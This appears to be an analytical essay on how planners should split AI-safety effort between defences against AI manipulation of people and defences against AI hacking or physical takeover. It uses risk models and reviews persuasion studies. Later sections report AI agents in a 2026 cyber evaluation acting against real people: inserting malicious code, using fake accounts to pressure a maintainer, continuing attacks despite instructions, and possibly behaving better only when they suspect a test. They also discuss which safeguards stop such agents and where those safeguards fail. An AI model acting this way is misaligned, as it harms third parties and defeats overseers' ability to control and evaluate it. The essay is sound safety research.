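In a later essay, Carlsmith describes an extreme case where an AI could take over very easily by a very wide variety of methods. Such an AI could get around any single obstacle, whether that was a hard-power defence or people who were impossible to manipulate, so how the planner divided effort between the two would hardly matter. Carlsmith finds this case disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities rise very quickly, but far from certain. By then, slightly weaker AI systems may have improved cybersecurity and monitoring, and other developers will probably have powerful systems too. In that case, defences can still block some routes to takeover, and it matters which ones they block.

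### What the view has to show about people

The view therefore requires more than the claim that hard power would be enough. In the two-route model, it also requires that the highest believable risk from manipulation be no greater than the hard-power risk that would remain if all safety effort went towards reducing it.

The view could also be right if manipulation defences work very badly. The model gives both kinds of defence the same k, but their values could differ. With b at 10 points and k at 3 for hard power, all effort should go to hard power even if a is 15 points, provided that spending the whole budget on manipulation defences would cut manipulation risk by no more than about 9%. A planner would need to test the defences to establish this, because measuring how manipulable people are without them would not be enough.

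Karnofsky came closer to claiming that the manipulation risk is small in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, after he joined the AI developer Anthropic. He argues that people overrate the danger of both persuasion and cyberattacks, and that the main danger is AI that can do research and development. AI systems would start a conflict with far fewer resources than people and would have to be the attackers, but better technology has allowed small groups to overcome both disadvantages in the past.

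Karnofsky judges a risk by asking what would happen if a huge number of capable minds suddenly began working on it. A million more scientists would produce much more science, but a million more experts in persuasion would achieve little, judging by political campaigns, which spend a great deal of money and effort to change very few votes. Some experiments with AI have found large effects on people's reported views, but Karnofsky suspects many of these involve topics the participants had not thought about and would not act on.

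Karnofsky gives separate reasons for doubting the danger of cyberattacks. Remote attacks on infrastructure have done little damage so far, and defenders could return to older, less convenient ways of working if the attacks got worse. His case looks weaker after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, although the break-in doesn't show that such attacks would be catastrophic. If planners now think b is higher, they have a reason to spend more on hard power, but they have learned nothing about a.

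The evidence about persuasion is evidence about what people are like, and it does bear on a. If political campaigns had found it easy to change votes, Karnofsky would have had much less reason to rank persuasion so far below research and development. Karnofsky still accepts that AI might learn to "mind-hack" people, and expects tests of political persuasion to give an early warning.

Karnofsky also makes an exception for AI companions and is "very worried" that they could win human allies through close relationships. Campaign results may be weak evidence about this, since a voter who ignores a stranger's advertisement might still do a favour for a companion of several years. A planner who takes the exception seriously has to allow for a high value of *a*.

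Only a narrow version of the view holds. A planner can put all safety effort into hard-power risk without measuring manipulability if defences against manipulation barely work, or if hard-power risk is so large and so hard to reduce that the risk left after all that effort would still exceed even a pessimistic estimate of manipulation risk. Karnofsky's 2022 argument supports a large hard-power risk, but the claim that manipulation risk is small by comparison rests on evidence about people, so further measurement could overturn it.

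## The view that people are already known to be manipulable enough

Other people think the evidence about manipulability is already good enough to act on. They believe an AI system could take control with modest influence over a few well-placed people, and that history and experiments show this much influence is achievable. They therefore want planners to fund manipulation defences now, and a more exact measurement would not change this conclusion.

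The argument works if even the lowest plausible level of manipulability is above the decision threshold, so the planner needs to know that level. The hard-power view depended on the highest plausible level.

### Many targets or few

How much the planner needs to know depends on how many people the AI system can try to manipulate. Suppose the system needs one well-placed person to cooperate and loses nothing when someone refuses. Suppose also that each person gives in with the same probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people gives in is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If finding a helper would bring a 15% risk of catastrophe, then a, the manipulation risk in the two-route model, is 15 points times that chance. With b at 10 points and k at 3, the best shares are as follows.

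| Chance that each person gives in | At least one of 200 gives in | Best manipulation share | At least one of 3 gives in | Best manipulation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 28% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2% | 98% | 56% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 57% | 49% | 45% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 57% | 88% | 55% |

With 200 targets, a planner who knows the chance is at least 2% can stop measuring, because the best share hardly changes above that. With three targets, the best share depends heavily on whether the chance is 2% or 50%.

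Refusals can expose the system if people report them. Suppose each refusal has a 10% chance of exposing the whole attempt, and let q be the chance that a given person agrees to help. Even with unlimited targets, the system then finds a helper before it is exposed with probability q/(q + 0.1(1 − q)), which is 17% if q is 2% and 91% if q is 50%. The best share of safety effort to devote to preventing manipulation is 27% in the first case and 55% in the second, so the planner again has a reason to measure q.

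### Human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, bases its argument mainly on the number of people an AI could target. An AI that wanted power could help several ambitious people try to take over a country, and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay's author expects an AI to find faster routes, but thinks this approach would work because Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte took over countries with human abilities. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and an AI controlling such a dictator could have people build the machines it needed to stop depending on them.

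The author also thinks recruits would be easy to find. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots and wrecked their lives for no gain. An AI might need only one recruit if that person ran an AI company, since the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people.

The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who thought that power resembles an efficient market. In the friend's view, people notice new tricks and push back, so a society is much harder to exploit than a computer with a security flaw. The author replies that political geniuses have overcome this resistance in troubled times. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for a crisis or help cause one.

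These historical cases show that a takeover of this kind is possible, but not how often an attempt succeeds. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many candidates helps less if they compete with each other or if one exposed plot makes everyone more wary. Lenin and Bonaparte also had the support of armed men when they seized power, so their careers are better evidence about persuasion combined with force than about persuasion alone.

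One commenter objected that evolution may already have brought humans close to the limit of persuasive ability, because persuading others has long helped people to survive and have children. Humans are unlikely to be as close to the limit in mathematics. The commenter therefore guessed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, but was unsure, because language models already wrote persuasive arguments.

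Another commenter had the impression that people who fall in love with chatbots are mostly older and about four-fifths female. The commenter thought an AI seeking power would have more use for young engineers and security experts, who seem to resist such attachments. If that is right, a planner may learn little from the most easily manipulated users about how manipulable the people with access are.

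### An adviser who is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is about a small number of officials. It describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, then learns to listen after the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI says that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician, and a think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents seem to confirm it. Much of this evidence comes from the AI, but the politician has no special reason to doubt the claim, since many of the AI's other surprising claims were true.

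The essay's author thinks it could be enough for an AI to convince officials of things that are only slightly outlandish, such as that a loyal colleague is a traitor. The author doesn't expect an AI to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that it would need to.

A commenter objects that governments already rely on biased advisers. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats they specialise in, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events become so hard to follow that officials have to defer to AI on almost everything. The author replies that human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision makers at once, and that politicians have still done most of the important thinking themselves. An AI, by contrast, might summarise most of what a politician reads.

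By the end of the exchange, the commenter agrees that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong name for this. The difference matters for measurement. An official who defers to an AI because it has been right for a year may be hard to persuade in a conversation with a stranger, so a study of such conversations could miss the danger. It would be more useful to know how often officials check what their AI tells them.

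People do not always check what an AI tells them. Another commenter mentions a British police force that banned Israeli football fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit by their team, which an AI had made up. The AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone. The case shows that a false claim from an AI can affect an official decision, but not how often this happens or whether an AI could choose which decision to affect.

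### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI systems can out-persuade skilled people. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved opinions than the control chat did.

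| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | choice of issues, eight hours of paid research, same prizes | 8.3 |
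| 43 of these debaters after coaching | about eight more hours of paid preparation | 9.7 |

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers and 4.6 more than the debaters. None of the 275 people did better than the AI average once the researchers had allowed for chance.

Coaching raised the debaters' persuasive effect by only about one point, which could be chance. They could practise with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Compared with AI conversations from the same experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind afterwards.

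The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and it tied with them, when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and held it to messages of human length. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

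This tie is consistent with the objection from evolution. People may have evolved to be nearly as persuasive as anyone can be in 54 words, but they did not evolve to write 294 words in a second. The AI's advantage could therefore be smaller in a phone call, where it can't talk much faster than people can listen, though the experiments did not test speech.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found in its two studies that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition.

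When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also gone after four and a half months. Fading would matter little if an AI needed an engineer to open a connection once, but a great deal if it needed an official's loyalty for years. An AI that talked to the official every day might be able to keep renewing its influence, but these experiments did not test that.

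The participants also had little reason to resist. They had chosen to take part and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Even so, fewer than half (48%) of those who opposed a proposal at first supported it after talking to an AI. An office-holder who risks prison or disgrace should be harder to persuade than someone giving away part of a £1 bonus. These results are strong evidence that AI persuades strangers in text better than skilled people do, but they don't show that it could reliably control a determined office-holder.

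### Steering people who don't notice

An AI adviser that could steer an official's choices unnoticed might never need to argue with them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Most of them did not know that the researchers had marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

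| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

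Adding doubts and caveats about the unsponsored books predicted the chatbots' success better than praising the sponsored ones. An adviser could use the same method to steer an official towards one of two candidates for a post without saying anything false.

However, the promoted books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and many participants may have lost nothing by taking the chatbot's suggestion. Participants could swap their book for $1, and only about 5% more of them wanted the dollar after the researchers revealed what the chatbot had been doing. The experiment shows that AI can covertly steer people between options that are about equally good, but an official asked to dismiss a trusted colleague has much more reason to look closely at the request.

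In a smaller experiment that is closer to sabotage, an AI raised the error rate of 108 people by 40 percentage points in 30 minutes, even though they had a $30 incentive. The task was realistic and involved 40,000 words of documents. The experiment is one of seven persuasion studies listed in a table in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other six found effects of 9 to 21 percentage points on topics such as propaganda, conspiracy theories and trivia. In the three of those that included a human comparison, AI did slightly worse than real propaganda, about as well as people on policy issues, and almost twice as well as people on trivia.

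Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, that people have more to lose from changing their beliefs in real life than in an experiment, and that competing messages may weaken each other. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will easily sway a whole electorate. They apply less to an AI that an official already consults every day, because it already reaches its target and may control which competing messages the official sees.

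### Can people adapt?

Some sceptics think AI will add little to the power of existing mass persuasion. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, takes this possibility seriously but still worries about persuasive AI, mainly because a few powerful actors could come to dominate public argument. As McKenna explains, the sceptical case draws on the idea that people are "epistemically vigilant", meaning that they have evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. On this view, vigilance keeps the effects of advertising and propaganda small, and better technology may not change this much.

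Vigilance may work badly on AI. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people treat confident, fluent and well-organised speech as a sign of competence. Developers train AI systems to produce what readers prefer, so the systems sound competent whether or not they are. The systems also don't face the consequences a human speaker would for misleading people. The experiments fit this argument. In the debating study, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

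People can still become more careful when someone tells them what to watch for. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that AI systems may have their own motives and may present only one side of an issue. The 3,208 American participants in their two experiments then discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. The warning reduced the AI's effect on those views by about 48%. Also telling people which way the AI would argue gave no detectable extra protection.

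This is some of the best evidence for the objection that societies adapt. But the warned shoppers in the e-book experiment chose sponsored books almost as often as unwarned shoppers, and Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation. Orchinik and Rand gave their warning just before the conversation. An official who heard such a warning once in a training course and then worked with a helpful AI for a year might well have stopped thinking about it.

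If such a warning did work on the people who matter, it would change how safety effort should be divided. Suppose it halved the manipulation risk at almost no cost. In the two-route model with k at 3, the best share of the remaining budget to spend on manipulation risk would be about 12 percentage points lower. A planner who took high manipulability as settled could miss this by looking only at how people behave without protection.

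Professionals who check an AI's work may also have to hold out against several rounds of argument from it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged an AI's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering, and added appeals to logic, credibility and emotion.

### Enough for what?

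To use the threshold argument, a planner needs a threshold that evidence could confirm and that specifies who must be influenced, what they must do, how soon and with what probability. One example is that each of 200 data-centre workers has at least a 2% chance of opening an outside connection within three months if an AI sets out to persuade them. Neither essay gives such a threshold. The first gives examples of people who took over countries, and the second says only that an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy".

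The experiments can't fill this gap, because they measured opinions, small donations and choices of books. A 13-point change in opinion is compatible with either 0.1% or 20% of the workers opening the connection. In the first table, the best manipulation share is 28% for the lower figure and 57% for the higher one.

The planner also needs to know how manipulable people must be before the split of effort should change, which may differ from how manipulable they must be for a catastrophe. People could be manipulable enough for an AI to take control even though hard-power defences are still the better use of the money, as in the last row of the two-programme example.

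The argument is most convincing when an AI can approach many people, refusals rarely raise the alarm, and planners can rule out a very low success rate. It is much weaker when the targets are a few office-holders. The experiments rule out neither a 2% nor a 50% chance that a given minister or company head would give in. In the example with three targets, the best share of safety effort for work on manipulation could therefore be anywhere between 10% and 55%.

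## The view that the same safeguards serve against both

In the arguments so far, manipulation and hard power are separate threats, and the safeguards against each compete for money. A planner might not have to choose between them if a capable AI system would combine the two threats and the same safeguards would stop both. The planner could then fund those safeguards without knowing how manipulable people are.

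Calling the two kinds of safety work "complementary" can mean that catastrophe needs both manipulation and hard power, that each defence is worth more when the other is strong, or that one safeguard works against both threats. These claims have different consequences for the value of measuring manipulability.

### An attack that combined the two

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

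In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A project maintainer had to approve the code before it could be added. The model used fake accounts it had created to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also points out.

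The malicious code was a form of hard power and the fake accounts were a form of manipulation, so the two threats can mix. It is less clear whether an attack needs both. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. In these scenarios, manipulation was one way to get malicious code in, but the models sometimes tried to deliver it without first trying to influence a human reviewer.

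### When catastrophe needs both

Catastrophe might require both manipulation and hard power. In Vermeer's account of human extinction, for example, the AI must control physical systems and also persuade people to help. If success at one is independent of success at the other, the risk is the chance that manipulation succeeds multiplied by the chance that hard power succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hard-power step succeeds 50% of the time, that a manipulation programme would cut the manipulation step's success rate by 30%, and that a hard-power programme would halve the hard-power step's success rate.

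| Success rate of the manipulation step | Risk with no programme | Risk with manipulation programme | Risk with hard-power programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

High manipulability triples the risk in every column, so the hard-power programme is better in both rows and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is zero.

The same thing happens when the planner can divide the budget. Let x be the share that goes to manipulation defences, j their strength, k the strength of hard-power defences, and A the risk with no defences at all. Then

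risk = A·exp(−jx)·exp(−k(1 − x))

Greater manipulability raises A, which multiplies the risk of every split by the same factor, so it doesn't change which split is best. The whole budget should go to manipulation defences if j is larger than k, and to hard-power defences if j is smaller. If j and k are equal, every split leaves the same risk.

This argument fails if manipulability also changes how well the defences work. Training might help less if staff are easy to deceive, and an AI might manipulate the supervisor who receives a monitor's alerts. Suppose k is 3, while j is 4 if people are less manipulable and 2 if they are more so.

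| People are | Risk with no defences | Risk if manipulation defences get everything | Risk if hard-power defences get everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| less manipulable | 10 points | 0.18 points | 0.50 points |
| more manipulable | 20 points | 2.71 points | 1.00 point |

In this case, the best choice depends on how manipulable people are, and greater manipulability is a reason to spend less on manipulation defences. When an attack needs both steps, blocking one is enough, so the planner should block whichever is easier. If the two rows are equally likely, the planner should put everything into hard-power defences for now, which leaves an average risk of 0.75 points. Knowing how manipulable people are before choosing would lower this to 0.59 points, so EVPI is about 0.16 points.

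Real threats probably include some attacks that need both steps and some that need only one. The two-route model covers attacks that need only one, with a for manipulation and b for hard power. Let d be the undefended risk from attacks that need both. If the two kinds of defence are equally strong,

risk = a·exp(−kx) + b·exp(−k(1 − x)) + d·exp(−k)

The last term does not contain x, so attacks that need both have no effect on the best split, however likely they are. Suppose a is 1 point, b is 2 and d is 27, so that nine-tenths of the danger comes from attacks that need both. With k at 3, manipulation defences should still get 38% of the budget. They should get the same share if a is 5, b is 10 and d is zero. If manipulation alone could never be enough, hard-power defences should get the whole budget, because they reduce both b and d while manipulation defences reduce only d.

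The July incident mainly bears on d. A planner who learned of it could reasonably raise their estimate of the total risk and leave the split unchanged. To change the split, a study would have to show how far an AI system could get through manipulation without hacking or other hard power, which is a narrower question than how manipulable people are.

### When each defence makes the other worth more

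In the earlier example of alternative routes, the two defences were complements. They would be substitutes if each were worth less when the other was strong. A cross-derivative distinguishes the two cases by measuring how the benefit of an extra dollar spent on one defence changes as spending on the other grows.

Let m be the chance that manipulation succeeds when the planner spends x on defences against it, and h the chance that hard power succeeds when the planner spends y. Spending lowers both chances, so the slopes m′ and h′ are negative. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of safety, S, is as follows.

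Alternative routes: S = (1 − m)(1 − h), so ∂²S/∂x∂y = m′h′ > 0

Joint steps: S = 1 − mh, so ∂²S/∂x∂y = −m′h′ < 0

The product of two negative slopes is positive, so the defences are complements when either route would be enough for catastrophe and substitutes when catastrophe needs both. Suppose, for example, that each defence cuts the success rate of its own route from 50% to 10%.

| Defences in place | Chance of safety if either route is enough | Chance of safety if catastrophe needs both |
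|---|---|---|
| neither | 25% | 75% |
| one | 45% | 95% |
| both | 81% | 99% |

The first defence adds 20 points in both columns. The second adds 36 points against alternative routes but only 4 against joint steps, where the first has already blocked most attacks. If an AI has to combine manipulation with hacking, the two abilities are complements for the AI, which makes the two defences substitutes for the planner rather than complements.

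If the defences really are complements, that is a good reason to fund both, but it doesn't say how much each should get. In the most extreme case, protection is only as good as the weaker defence:

protection = min(x/t, 1 − x)

Here t is the number of dollars the planner must spend on manipulation defences to match each dollar of hard-power defences. Suppose t is 1 if people are less manipulable and 2 if they are more manipulable, and the planner thinks the two cases are equally likely.

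If the planner knows t, the best manipulation share is t/(1 + t), which is 50% when t is 1 and 67% when t is 2. Protection is then 1/2 or 1/3, or 5/12 on average. A planner who doesn't know t should choose 50%, which gives protection of 1/2 or 1/4, or 3/8 on average. Knowing t therefore raises average protection by 11%. Since protection in this example is proportional to the budget, knowing t is worth as much as an 11% larger budget, and the planner could spend up to a tenth of the existing budget to learn it.

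The gain depends on how uncertain the ratio t is. If t could only be 1 or 1.1, knowing it exactly would be worth about as much as a 2% larger budget. There can be good reason to measure manipulability even if each defence is nearly useless without the other.

### One safeguard for both

Researchers who study terrorism have modelled safeguards that protect many targets at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, starts with a defender who guards separate sites, where money spent on one doesn't protect the others. Powell then adds the option of paying for border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, any of which protects every site if it succeeds. A defender who stops the attackers at the border doesn't need to know which site they were heading for.

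*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) identifies the main drawback of defensive measures as attackers' tendency to switch to another method, place or target. A safeguard that covers all of these has the further advantage of leaving attackers fewer alternatives.

In the AI case, manipulation and hard power take the place of Powell's sites. A shared safeguard is one that lowers the risk from both. In the two-route model, let c be its strength and s the share of the budget that it gets. Then

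risk = exp(−cs)·[a·exp(−kx) + b·exp(−ky)], where s + x + y = 1

Suppose the planner has put everything into the shared safeguard and considers moving a small amount to manipulation defences. Each dollar moved gives up a reduction in the total risk, in proportion to c(a + b), and gains a reduction in the manipulation risk, in proportion to ka. The move is not worth making if c/k is at least a/(a + b), which is manipulation's share of the total undefended risk. The same reasoning applies to hard power. The shared safeguard should therefore get the whole budget when c/k is at least as large as the larger of the two shares. (The risk function is convex, so if no small move helps, no large one does.)

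If the risk from hard power (b) is 10 points, it makes up two-thirds of the total risk when the risk from manipulation (a) is 5 points. When a is 15, manipulation makes up three-fifths of the total. A shared safeguard at least two-thirds as strong as the specific defences should then get all the effort in both cases, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about a is zero. For example, if the strength of the specific defences (k) is 3 and that of the shared safeguard (c) is 2, the shared safeguard leaves a risk of 2.0 points when a is 5 and 3.4 when a is 15. The best split between the two specific defences would leave 3.2 and 5.5 points.

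A somewhat weaker shared safeguard should get only part of the budget, as the following illustrative figures show for k at 3.

| Strength of shared safeguard, c/k | Best use of the budget if a = 5 | Best use of the budget if a = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 38% manipulation, 62% hard power | 57% manipulation, 43% hard power |
| 0.55 | 16% hard power, 84% shared | 7% manipulation, 93% shared |
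| 0.6 | 10% hard power, 90% shared | 100% shared |
| 0.67 or more | 100% shared | 100% shared |

Below 0.5, the shared safeguard should get no effort. The larger of the two remaining risks is always at least half of their total, so a specific defence against it does more good.

The required strength also depends on how uncertain the planner is about a. If a could be as low as 1 point, hard power might make up 91% of the risk, and c/k would have to be at least 0.91. If a could have any value, the shared safeguard would have to be as strong against each route as the specific defence.

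*Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets* (Hausken, 2019) reaches similar limits for a defender who can protect two assets separately or together. The defender should use only general protection if a unit of it costs no more than a unit of the cheaper special protection, and only special protection if a general unit costs at least as much as the two assets' special units together. With equally strong specific defences, these limits correspond to c/k of 1 and 0.5. They do not depend on the assets' values, so a defender unsure of those values could still apply them. The match is not exact, because Hausken's defender has no fixed budget and faces an attacker who also chooses how much effort to make.

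Shared safeguards become more attractive as the number of threats grows. Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, calculated how best to divide a budget for protecting cities that each contain several assets. As they increased the number of assets per city, the best plan shifted money from individual assets to protections that covered many of them. Similarly, if an AI had ten equally dangerous routes to control and each needed its own defence, the whole budget should go to a shared safeguard even if it were only a tenth as strong against each route. Bostrom's and Carlsmith's long lists of ways an AI could gain power are therefore a better argument for shared safeguards than for hard-power defences alone.

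However, it may not be possible to spend the whole budget usefully on a shared safeguard. A company that already requires two people to approve every dangerous action gains little by spending more on approvals. Suppose only 40% of the budget can usefully go to a strong shared safeguard. With k at 3, manipulation defences should then get 18% of the original budget if a is 5 and 37% if a is 15. These shares differ by about 18 percentage points, the same as with no shared safeguard, because lowering both risks in the same proportion leaves their ratio unchanged.

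### Which safeguards cover both

Training models not to seek power is the most obvious safeguard against both, since a model that doesn't try to take control isn't dangerous by either route. But Mythos 5 does not seem to have been seeking power for its own sake. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its task, and deception was a by-product. The training would therefore have to cover the wider failing that *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

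Newer models do look better in this respect. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of trials, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. When Mythos 5.1 held back, it mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. The same reasoning applies equally to deceiving someone, so training that instils it could protect against both hacking and deception.

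It is hard to say how much of the improvement is real. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of trials. If the suspicion explains most of the fall, the newer models might behave much worse when they do not suspect a test.

Asking models what they think of an attack is also an unreliable check. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with extra information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 pieces of information added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although when asked separately it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

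Identity checks don't depend on the model's good behaviour. An AI agent needs an account to submit code to a project and may need several more to put pressure on the maintainer, so a check that blocks false accounts hinders both kinds of attack. In one simulated trial, Mythos 5 could not pass a test meant to stop automated sign-ups and concluded that it could not get in that way. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the reasons they gave were mainly practical obstacles like this one. This suggests that such obstacles work, but also that these models might have attacked more often without them. A more capable model might get past the same checks, and an identity check does nothing to stop an AI adviser whose identity everyone already knows.

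Restricting internet access guards against both threats, because an agent with no outside connection can neither send code to a stranger nor write to one. AISI tightened its controls in response to the incident. As AISI (2026) argues, test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. But this safeguard still depends partly on people if the night-shift engineer in the data centre can open a connection when an AI asks for one.

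Two-person approval depends on people more directly. Suppose an AI needs both approvers to agree, and each gives in to manipulation independently with the same probability. If that probability is 2%, a second approver cuts the risk by 98%. If it is 50%, a second approver only halves the risk, and reduces it even less if the second person tends to trust the first. Two-person approval also helps against a hacker who has stolen one employee's password, but not against one who finds a flaw that bypasses the approval system.

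A better design would require an attacker to both manipulate a person and hack the software. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of manipulating an operator and a 10% chance of hacking the control software. If either would be enough to start a dangerous process, the risk is 19%. If the process can start only with both the operator and the software, the risk is 1%. Levitin and Hausken (2012), in *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks*, similarly distinguish between systems that fail when an attacker destroys any one element and those that fail only when the attacker destroys them all. Defenders prefer the second kind, as Hausken (2017) confirms for systems with two components in *Special versus general protection and attack of parallel and series components*.

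In the July incident, one maintainer rejected the malicious code and resisted pressure from the fake accounts, which supports human approval as a safeguard against both threats. But AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. If people are the safeguard, its strength depends on how manipulable they are, so the case for ignoring manipulability is much weaker.

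Suppose k is 3 and b is 10 points, as before. If people are less manipulable, a is 5 and c is 2.4, so the whole budget should go to the shared safeguard. If they are more manipulable, a is 15 and c is 1.2, so none of it should. When the two cases are equally likely, the planner should put about half of the budget into the shared safeguard, which leaves an average risk of 4.3 points. Learning how manipulable people are before dividing the budget would lower this to 3.4 points, so EVPI is about 0.9 points. A shared safeguard makes manipulability irrelevant to the split only if it stays strong when people are easy to manipulate. Automated identity checks may meet this condition better than approval by colleagues.

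For safeguards that don't depend on human judgement, measuring how well they work would be more useful than measuring human manipulability. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, point out that decision makers find it fairly easy to choose which targets to strengthen, but much harder to compare strengthening targets with something as different as border security. In their case study of important sites in Wisconsin, the best allocation was sometimes substantially better than the historical one. Yolmeh and colleagues found that their results were particularly sensitive to how much protection each option bought for the money, which planners often don't know.

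The same uncertainty could add considerable risk in the AI case. Suppose a and b are both known to be 10 points, k is 3, and c is equally likely to be 0.9 or 2.7. The planner should put 39% of the budget into the shared safeguard and divide the rest evenly, for an average risk of 4.2 points. If the planner could learn c first, it would put either none or all of the budget into the shared safeguard, and the average risk would fall to 2.9 points. Knowing how well the safeguard works would therefore reduce the average risk by 1.3 points, even though the planner has nothing left to learn about manipulability.

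## How much a wrong split costs

A planner who never learns how manipulable people are will probably choose a split that is somewhat wrong. The views differ first on how much that matters. The case for measuring before acting holds only if the wrong split does much worse than the best one. People who hold one of the other views can accept that a study would change which split looks best and still see little reason to fund it, if the old split would have done almost as well.

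### Why small errors are cheap

At the best split, moving one dollar from one defence to the other does almost no harm, because the gain on one side nearly equals the loss on the other. Each further dollar does more harm than the one before, because it is taken from a defence with less money left and added to one that already has too much. The total loss therefore grows with roughly the square of the error.

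In the two-route model, where each route alone could cause a catastrophe, there is an exact formula. If d is the distance between the chosen share and the best one, and both defences get some money at the best split, then

risk = lowest possible risk × [exp(kd) + exp(−kd)]/2

For small errors, this is approximately the lowest possible risk multiplied by 1 + (kd)²/2. When k is 3, putting the whole budget into one route would cut the risk from that route by 95%, and errors have the following effects.

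| Distance from the best share | Increase in the remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1% |
| 10 percentage points | 5% |
| 20 percentage points | 19% |
| 40 percentage points | 81% |

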